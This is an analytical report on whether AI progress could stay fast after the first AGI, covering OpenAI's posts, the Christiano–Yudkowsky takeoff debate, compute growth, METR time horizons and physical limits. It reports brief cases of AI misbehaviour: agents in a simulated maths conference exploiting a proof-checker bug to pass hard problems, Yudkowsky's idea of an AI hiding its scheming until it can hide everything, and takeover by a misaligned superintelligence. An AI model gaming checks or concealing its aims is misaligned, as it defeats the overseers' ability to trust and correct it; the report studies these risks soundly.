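# Fast takeoff after the first AGI: could progress keep its pace, and what would follow?

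## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

In AI research, "takeoff" is the transition from the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to much more capable systems. AGI here means an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. The transition ends with superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans, including large groups of experts, in virtually all domains. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years, and a slow one takes longer.

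One compact version of the worry about takeoff comes from a company that is trying to build such systems. On 24 February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Under the heading "The long term" it set out an argument in four sentences, which break down into these steps:

1. The first AGI will be one point on a continuum of intelligence.
2. Progress will likely continue beyond that point.
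3. It may keep up the rate of the past decade, and for a long time.
4. If it does, the world could become extremely different from today's.
5. The risks could then be extraordinary.

OpenAI names two such risks. One is a misaligned superintelligence, which pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The other is an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, large enough for it to impose its will on all rivals.

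OpenAI calls continued progress likely but a sustained rate only possible, and everything it says next depends on that being true. Elsewhere in the post, it acknowledges that progress could hit a wall. A slowdown in AI would therefore leave the warning's condition unmet without refuting the warning.

Some of the steps are also weaker than they seem. A continuum implies that levels of intelligence above the human one exist, but they may be much harder to reach than the levels below. The step from capable AI to a changed world assumes that people use the AI or that it acts on its own. And an extremely different world need not be dangerous. OpenAI supports the claim of danger only with its two examples, so the last step is about as strong as they are.

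OpenAI did not specify what it was measuring when it wrote of a decade's "rate of progress". Its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, later gave a sense of how much AI had progressed in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He recalled that conversation models in papers from 2015 produced something close to gibberish, and that by 2025 AI was solving very hard open research problems. He estimated that the industrial revolution took a few centuries and the agricultural revolution a few millennia.

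The argument depends partly on how AGI is defined. In the 2023 post, OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a higher bar than human parity and leaves less distance between the first AGI and superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft requires the system to outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks and generate at least $100 billion in profit. Because definitions differ this much, people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

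### A steady pace, or AI that speeds itself up

The passage is easy to confuse with the next paragraph of the post, which is about AI that accelerates science. OpenAI writes there that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. It expects that even a transition that starts slowly would go fast in its final stages. The word "takeoff" appears only in that paragraph, where OpenAI says it thinks a slower takeoff is easier to make safe.

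A steady pace requires only that AI keep improving at the old rate, whatever supplies the effort. Self-acceleration requires a feedback loop strong enough to raise that rate, with better AI shortening the wait for better AI still. "Fast takeoff" usually refers to self-acceleration. A steady pace can also produce one, but only if superintelligence is close to AGI, and nobody has measured that gap. If it amounts to two years of progress at the old rate, a steady pace crosses it in two years, which is a fast takeoff. A ten-year gap would take ten years, which is a slow takeoff, though a strong enough feedback loop could shorten that to a year or two.

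OpenAI's warning about a sustained pace therefore doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. If progress continued at the old rate for a long time, it might still make the world extremely different, so finding self-improving AI far-fetched isn't enough reason to dismiss the warning.

### Good's loop and Bostrom's clock

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described this feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, as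 long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

The argument doesn't include a timescale. Each machine might design a better successor but take longer to do so than the previous machine did, because the easy improvements go first. In that case the explosion would peter out. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, in a scheme that AI Impacts reproduces. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A two-year takeoff, which this report counts as fast, is moderate on his scale. Bostrom also supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage", which OpenAI's "decisive superintelligence lead" closely resembles.

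### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's objection

Takeoff speed is hard to measure by duration when nobody agrees on when a takeoff starts or ends. In the essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher who expects a slow takeoff, proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff involves growth more than six times as fast as today's. Doubling in one year requires 100%.

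Christiano argues that whoever can build an incredibly capable AI could have built a somewhat worse one a little earlier, and that the worse one would already transform the economy almost as much. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, predicted in a September 2021 online exchange with Christiano that growth would stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly, with no period of wild growth first. He granted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew a bit more slowly. Chimpanzees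 have most of the human brain's machinery, but they have not built spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

He had other reasons to expect output to stay flat while AI advanced. Regulators delay products such as self-driving cars, perhaps for longer than the whole takeoff would last. An AI that could hide most but not all of its scheming would also have a motive to do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything.

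Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, so a small change could release a large unused ability. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would find such an easy gain early. Yudkowsky answered that evolution never selected humans for nuclear engineering either, yet brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough for it. He concluded that there must be designs in which a small addition opens up many domains at once. That seems right, but I don't think one case from evolution can settle whether an industry that spends heavily on looking for such designs would find one suddenly or work towards it gradually.

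Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that AI which improves AI leads to runaway growth. In a passage Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky imagines minds running a million times faster than human ones, which would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer hardware. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration would start early and in milder form.

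Christiano's test has a weakness, whoever is right. It measures AI's effect on the economy, which could look quite different from progress in the laboratory. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow for years while it is too small to move the total, and then become large enough to dominate it. Output then jumps even though technical progress is gradual, and Christiano's test may classify this as a fast takeoff.

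### The first replies to OpenAI

OpenAI's continuum is closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's, but Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, accepted the passage outright. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shared a draft with Soares, who published his responses as *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. Soares wrote "+1" beside the argument about sustained progress and again beside the sentences about AGI speeding itself up. Altman left both passages unchanged in the final version.

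Soares rejected OpenAI's remedy, which was to release successively stronger systems so that the transition would be gradual and institutions would have time to adapt. He expected a sharp change whatever the release schedule, and he doubted that continuous deployment would do much to slow or smooth a "foom", the field's slang for a sudden burst of self-improvement. He guessed that early AGIs could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world, so he thought wide access to them in the short term was reckless.

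In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander argued that a company that wants gradual adaptation should release a system, wait until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can, and only then release the next. He complained that OpenAI had instead put out ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

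Alexander then guessed at reasons OpenAI might have had for hurrying, including one about takeoff speed. The idea is that if developers use up the easy algorithmic improvements now, later progress will have to wait for more computing hardware, which is slow to build and hard to hide. The period between slightly superhuman and vastly superhuman AI would then last longer. Alexander doubted this plan because it would work only if hurrying now did give people more time later, and if companies and governments behaved well when the stakes were highest. He still welcomed the post's promises, including independent audits.

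Both men already worried about superintelligence, so their acceptance of the premises is weak evidence that the premises are true. But it does show that the 2023 dispute was over what OpenAI should do about a takeoff that the company said might be fast.

### How OpenAI's view has moved

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to view AGI as a "discontinuous moment" but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder reported this as a significant revision. But the 2023 post already placed the first AGI on a continuum, so the change must be older than that. OpenAI's own example of the old view is its 2019 decision to hold back the language model GPT-2. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, disputes that example and says the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the gradual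 approach. The more telling difference from 2023 is that the 2025 page doesn't mention AI that accelerates its own progress.

It also drew criticism for the word "continuous". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) pointed out that forecasters use the word for progress that stays on its trend line, however steep the line. OpenAI had treated continuity as a reason for optimism about learning as it went, while predicting a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. OpenAI wrote only that this transformation would start within a few years, so the response overstates the prediction by reading it as centuries of change within that time, but its point about the word holds. Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* when he writes that the face of Everest is continuous, but nobody should ski down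 it. In the model he describes there, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

The idea of self-acceleration returned in June 2025, when Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started." He used "takeoff" for something already under way, before there was agreement that AGI existed. AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and he raised the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year, or a month. Yet he expected the experience to feel manageable, because exponential progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media over the claim. Altman's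 description of an exponential curve is correct, but an exponential at a fixed rate is the steady pace of 2023, and doing a decade's research in a month would depart from that pace.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) leaves open how fast AI will develop and spread. It describes two schools of thought: in one, AI is a "normal technology" to which society adapts in the usual way, and in the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has not seen before. OpenAI thought the first school's picture fit AI at roughly its 2025 level, and it outlined policies for both. It expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" despite rapid gains in capability, and it raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as systems came closer to recursive self-improvement.

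In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) did not forecast takeoff speed. He wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, that this "requires time", and that OpenAI expected periods of working with governments and rival developers on serious problems before going further. He called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced. A fast takeoff would take away the time to adapt, and Altman did not explain how his approach would cope with one.

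On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* of a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. If development stays on its path, he expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones, from systems that increasingly drive their own development. He combines two claims that OpenAI made in separate paragraphs in 2023, and he is nearly confident where OpenAI wrote "possibly". He bases this forecast on internal results that he does not present in the essay, so outsiders cannot check it. He also concludes that no laboratory, including OpenAI, has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

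## What would another decade at the same pace amount to?

The decade before OpenAI's 2023 post ran roughly from AlexNet to ChatGPT. AlexNet was the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognizing objects in photographs, and its success led the field to adopt large networks trained on graphics chips. There is no agreed unit for measuring progress from labelling a photograph to holding a conversation, but the resources behind it are easier to count. The main one is compute, the computing work used to train, run or experiment with AI systems. In the same post, OpenAI also suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

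### Three growth rates, multiplied

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) breaks the past decade's growth into three factors. Better hardware increased the compute a dollar buys about 1.5 times a year, as it has for six decades. Spending on that hardware grew about 2.5 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about 3 times a year, which means that each year a system needed about a third as much compute to reach the same performance. This last figure rests on studies of how much compute it takes to train a network that matches AlexNet's 2012 score. That amount has kept shrinking, mostly through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. The paper's decade ends a few years later than OpenAI's, but the paper describes compute growth as steady for ten years or longer, so the same rates apply to both.

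Hardware and spending together increase compute by a factor of 3.75 a year, which is consistent with the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used in the largest training runs. Multiplying this by the gain in algorithms gives 11.25, the yearly growth factor for effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 and compound it to get the ten-year totals.

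| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5x | about 58x |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5x | about 9,500x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | about 59,000x |
| Effective compute, unrounded | 11.25x | about 32 billion x |
| Effective compute, rounded down | 10x | 10 billion x |

For every copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could in principle run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

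The total depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold a year for modern models, which would raise the total from 10 billion to about 33 trillion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 on its training measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, which would give a ten-year total of about 6 billion. The high and low totals differ by a factor of about 5,000, but at tenfold growth a year, the world would reach a given level less than four years later in the low case than in the high one.

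### If spending stopped growing

Genewein and colleagues expect sceptics to doubt the growth in spending, and a 9,500-fold increase is a lot to ask of investors. They therefore also work out a cautious case in which only hardware and algorithms keep improving. The cost of running a fixed piece of AI work would then fall by a factor of at least 4 each year. At a factor of 4, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten.

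Recent prices have fallen more than fourfold a year. In one analysis, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, and in another by a factor of 13. In November 2025 OpenAI called a 40-fold annual drop a reasonable estimate for the preceding few years. At that rate, the billion-dollar workload would cost under $1,000 in less than four years. But prices also fall when companies compete harder or run their models more efficiently, and companies can't keep cutting their profit margins indefinitely, so the fourfold rate is safer to project over a decade.

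Costs are still falling in the newest releases, by their developer's account. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September, by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost. This is a company's own result on one test, for two models released less than three months apart, so it would be rash to infer an annual rate from it.

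Genewein and colleagues call the outcome of the cautious case "cognitive industrialization". Mechanical industry made goods standard and suppliers interchangeable, and cheap AI would do the same for any mental work that today's systems can do. Their examples include proving results in the mathematics of fluid flow, translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and fixing nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. They imagine almost anyone being able to have AI do such work for a few dollars. If the price fell fourfold every year, work that costs a few million dollars now would cost a few dollars in ten years.

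None of this requires the best models to get any better. It doesn't need the full decade either, since five years at the fourfold rate would bring the billion-dollar workload down to about $1 million. But it could fall short in several ways. Tasks that still need a person would hold back everything that depends on them. More advanced models might need much more compute, and much useful work might require those models. In computer security, for example, cheap AI helps attackers as well as defenders, so both would spend more on it and neither could make do with last year's system. Developers might also use most of the new compute for research instead of serving customers.

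### Why effective compute is not capability

Making a system a million times cheaper to run does not by itself make it more capable. Whether growth in effective compute would lead to superintelligence depends on how much more capable AI becomes with each increase, which is much less certain than the growth rates.

Part of the answer comes from scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. In their simplest form, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same fraction. Suppose that fraction is 0.9. The first tenfold increase then removes 10% of the original error, but each later one removes less, and the tenth removes only about 4%. After all ten, compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion and about 35% of the original error remains.

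Those steps may not be small in practice, because the formula covers prediction error and not what a model can do. Removing the last errors from a long proof may be worth more than removing the first ones. Genewein and colleagues leave open how capability grows with effective compute. If steady gains in capability require exponentially growing effective compute, then even tenfold growth a year produces only steady gains. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially as well. They also note that scaling laws have predicted results well over limited ranges, but that the simple versions sometimes break down.

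Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the product of two inputs, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. They measure the effect of each input as an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when that input rises by 1%. Elasticities can shrink. If there were a hard ceiling on what models can do, efficiency could keep accelerating while capability stalled. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Better algorithms might improve narrow capabilities much more than broad ones. In that case, another decade of efficiency gains could produce models that are superb at optimizing code but do far less for other work.

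Measuring capability directly would avoid the problem, if anyone could do it. The best-known attempt at a single score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch compares the index with data on training compute to estimate how much progress came from more compute and how much from better software. As Globaia explains beside its chart of the index, the scale is linear but arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks, and refits everything as new results come in.

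Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale can measure the pace of AI progress. Each additional degree Celsius on a thermometer means the same amount of extra heat, but Lewis argues that AI has no scale with that property. Benchmark scores put models in roughly the right order without showing how far apart they are. He gives the example of a hypothetical test of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would transform the world and further gains would matter much less. Lewis concludes that if scores give only an order, we cannot use them to determine how fast AI is progressing or whether it is accelerating.

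This complicates OpenAI's claim about sustaining a rate, because two people could agree on every benchmark result of the next ten years and still disagree about whether progress had kept its pace. The scores still have some use despite Lewis's objection. If the slope of one index changes while the method of measurement stays the same, that is at least a reason to look for a change in the world. The claim is also easier to believe if several dissimilar measures show the same change at about the same time.

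### What has happened since 2023

Someone who checked OpenAI's forecast after one year would have thought it was failing. GPT-4, released less than three weeks after the post, scores 126.2 in Epoch AI's table, and the best model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scores 126.5. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Then the index began to climb quickly. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, which saw the first reasoning models, those that work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. If effective compute really grew tenfold a year over this period, each tenfold increase added about 14 points.

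Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change a little earlier, with a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it cautions that estimates from before 2023 are shaky. On this measure, AI has more than kept its earlier pace. However, much of the increase followed a single change of method, and progress since April 2024 looks steady at the faster rate rather than still accelerating.

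Newer data suggest the slope may have changed again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the baseline growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

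METR is better known for a measure with a more intuitive unit, human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that ordinary benchmarks are too easy for later models or too hard for earlier ones, whereas GPT-2 and much later models can be compared on one chart using human working time.

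The horizon has grown exponentially, and its growth sped up at about the same time as the ECI's. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year from then on, so it went from doubling every seven and a half months to doubling every three and a half. The post also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. As late as November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, drawing on MIT Technology Review, still gave the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months.

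The two measures agree more closely than their shapes suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 8 points a year, the horizon doubles every seven and a half months, and at 14 points, about every 4.3 months. The same progress therefore looks linear on the index and exponential in hours. The agreement is not independent confirmation, though, because the rule was fitted to the models in METR's own sample.

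Individual benchmarks have been saturated very quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Genewein and colleagues take such fast saturation as a hint that capability has recently grown faster than linearly. The hint is weak, because if a test's problems are all about equally hard, a model that improves steadily will fail nearly all of them for a while and then solve nearly all of them soon after.

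### How far do the measures reach into real work?

All these measures favour tasks with checkable answers. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models on such tasks, so models could improve faster on them than on other tasks. METR tried to correct for this by using much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, Newsroom America reports, but work that required judgment lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

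*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Naam argues that the famous charts are misleading about the present as well as the future. He used figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI work inside their own companies. At 80% success, models complete tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and around 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam acknowledges that part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

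A fixed 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems to, because it is only about five doublings. At four months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark by less than two years. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies. If that continued, benchmark results could keep improving at the same pace for a decade while ordinary work changed far less. Four or five months of data from one company can't establish that the gap is widening, but whether it does is the right thing to watch.

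### Ten more years on the time-horizon chart

In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours, or two working days, and a work-year has 2,080 hours.

If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would double about 17 times in ten years and reach 2.3 million hours. That is about 1,100 work-years, or the work of 110 people for a decade. If it doubled every four months, it would double 30 times and reach 17 billion hours, or about 8 million work-years, which is roughly the work of a million people for eight years.

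The starting point hardly affects the ten-year result. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the human testers really needed. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at a four-month doubling time that is only about five months of progress. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but even a 10% change matters a lot over ten years. A doubling time of 4.4 months leads to a horizon of about 1.2 million work-years, and one of 3.6 months leads to 83 million. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable testers, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

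The time horizon stops making sense as a measure long before either endpoint. It compares a model with a person who does the same task, and nobody works for more than about 40 years. The extrapolated horizon passes that limit after about seven years at the slower doubling rate and about four at the faster one, and beyond it there is no person to compare the model with. Large organizations complete projects that take thousands of work-years, but they divide the work among people who know different things, and the result depends as much on how well those people coordinate as on how long any of them can keep at a task. Some of METR's times are already estimates because no tester finished the task.

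On the ECI, ten years at 14 points a year would add 140 points, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. No existing benchmark has problems hard enough to show what a model with that score could do. OpenAI had the same difficulty in its November 2025 post. It expected systems that could soon do tasks that take a person days or weeks, but wrote that "we do not know how to think about" systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries. On the faster trend, the chart reaches a century of work in under five years.

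## Could progress stop or slow sharply soon after human level?

Extrapolations like these assume that AI does not stall around human level. It might stall there because human intelligence is close to the most that this technology can reach, or because developers run short of the money, electricity, chips and data that have driven progress so far.

### Is human level a ceiling?

Narrow AI systems have not stopped at human level. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it went straight past human players in all three. Board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is little evidence about general intelligence. But it does suggest that human level is not a particular barrier on tasks where a system can still get useful feedback beyond it.

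Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems as well as single ones. Their reasons mainly concern the advantages of digital hardware. A language model can already read several books in seconds. Faster chips let it think faster, and more chips let it follow more lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Operators can pause it, back it up, move it to a better computer, or copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Identical copies can pool their learning by averaging the changes that each one's experience would make to the model. All of these advantages grow with compute, whereas a human expert takes decades to train and can't be duplicated.

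If no AI ever became more capable than one competent person but effective compute kept growing, developers might still run millions of human-level AIs within a few years. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A large enough organization of human-level AIs might meet that standard on some problems even if no member were a genius. Genewein and colleagues leave open which problems those are.

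Whether progress slows sharply soon after human level depends on whether additional copies of an AI keep adding to research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, in *Rebooting the Singularity*, assume that research effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of AI researchers. A reader of their forum post objected that each human researcher brings new ideas, training and experience, while copies of an AI are identical. One author replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer. A company that hires ever more engineers has to settle for weaker ones, but the thousandth copy of Ava is as good as the first and can retrain in a new specialty. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots and be "a literal groupthink factory". Developers could train copies differently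 to get some variety, though this would take extra compute. Researchers don't yet know how far a group of near-identical models can outperform its individual members.

### The limits in theory and in physics

Machine intelligence has a theoretical upper bound far above the human level. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, defined intelligence as an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could in principle simulate. Simpler tasks count for more, because each additional bit in the shortest program that describes a task halves the task's weight. A chess engine scores poorly because it fails at almost everything except chess.

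AIXI is the hypothetical agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its world and assigns simpler ones a higher probability. It updates those probabilities after each observation, then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. No computer can run AIXI, but programmers can write approximations that are guaranteed to improve with more compute.

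So the scale of intelligence extends above human level, but that doesn't mean anyone can build systems that reach those higher levels. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for only linear gains. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that average performance across all computable worlds may have little to do with usefulness in ours.

Even a superintelligence would face limits. It could not send signals faster than light, and it would have to wait for experiments on living bodies to run their course. Some mathematical questions have no computable answer. But we can rarely tell from such limits where AI would stop in practice. Chess engines, for example, beat every human, even though no machine will ever play provably perfect chess because the tree of possible games is too large to search.

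In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to estimate how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits. They think a human brain learns what it knows with about 10^24 computing operations, and they suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 to train, or 100,000 times as many. Software would then have to become 100,000 times more efficient to learn as efficiently as a brain. They guess that another 10-million-fold improvement is possible beyond that.

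Chips could improve by an estimated further factor of a million if engineers approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. The current way of making chips allows only a factor of 100 of that. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billion-fold using all the energy of the sun.

We can compare these figures with the three growth rates of the past decade, but only roughly, because hardware spending is not quite the same as the number of chips produced.

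| Factor | Room before physical limits | Growth in ten years at the old rate | Years until the room runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (3x a year) | 10^12 | about 59,000x | about 25 |
| Chip technology (1.5x a year) | 10^6, or 10^2 with current methods | about 58x | about 34, or 11 with current methods |
| Chip production (2.5x a year) | 10^5 on Earth | about 9,500x | about 13 |

On these numbers, physics would allow one more decade of progress at the old pace, but a second decade would need new kinds of chips and probably energy from space. Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold increase in effective compute with a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the 23 powers of ten available on Earth amount to between seven and eight such jumps. Their software figure is the least certain, as they stress. If the first expert-level AI took only 10^27 operations to train, there would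 be a hundred times less room for improvement beyond it. Progress could also slow for many other reasons well before it reached any of these limits.

### Could AI get stuck at what people already know?

Language models learn mostly from human writing, which is a reason to expect them to level off near the human level. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that they will not even reach it, because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. He wants systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data. But he objects only to one method, so if he is right, AGI will come later and from a different design, and there is no obvious reason for that design to level off near the human level.

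Genewein and colleagues describe a more general version of the worry, which they call the "abstraction barrier" and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. Without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation, the model seems very unlikely to work its way to general relativity. People formed such concepts over centuries of observing and testing the world, while current models learn them from text people have written. If the worry is right, the models' rapid gains on benchmarks reflect mastery of what humans already know, and the gains could fade as less of that knowledge is left to learn.

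It's a good thought experiment, but no single person in 1600 could have derived general relativity either. It took telescopes, experiments and many generations of scientists. If forming new concepts requires experiments, AI could still form them, but only as fast as the experiments run, so progress would slow rather than stop. Recent mathematical results don't settle whether AI can form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computing. The proof would be new knowledge, but it concerns a question that people had already posed using existing concepts.

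Human judgment also limits AI through training. Developers improve a model by scoring its answers, and it isn't clear who or what can score work that no human understands. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick quickly spread to other agents, although some objected and tried to alert the organizers. If developers had trained a model on the checker's results, it would have become better at exploiting the bug.

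A programmer can repair a proof checker, but judging a long-term business strategy or a philosophical argument involves no comparable tool to repair. METR also found current models lagging in these areas. So a plateau might be uneven, with AI far above us in mathematics and code but stuck near our level in fields where only people can judge the result.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence. He doubts that the intelligence of self-improving AI will then grow exponentially or faster until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He argues that defenders of this claim haven't given good enough reasons to believe it, not that it is impossible. The claim is stronger than OpenAI's, so an objection to it could succeed without ruling out steady progress.

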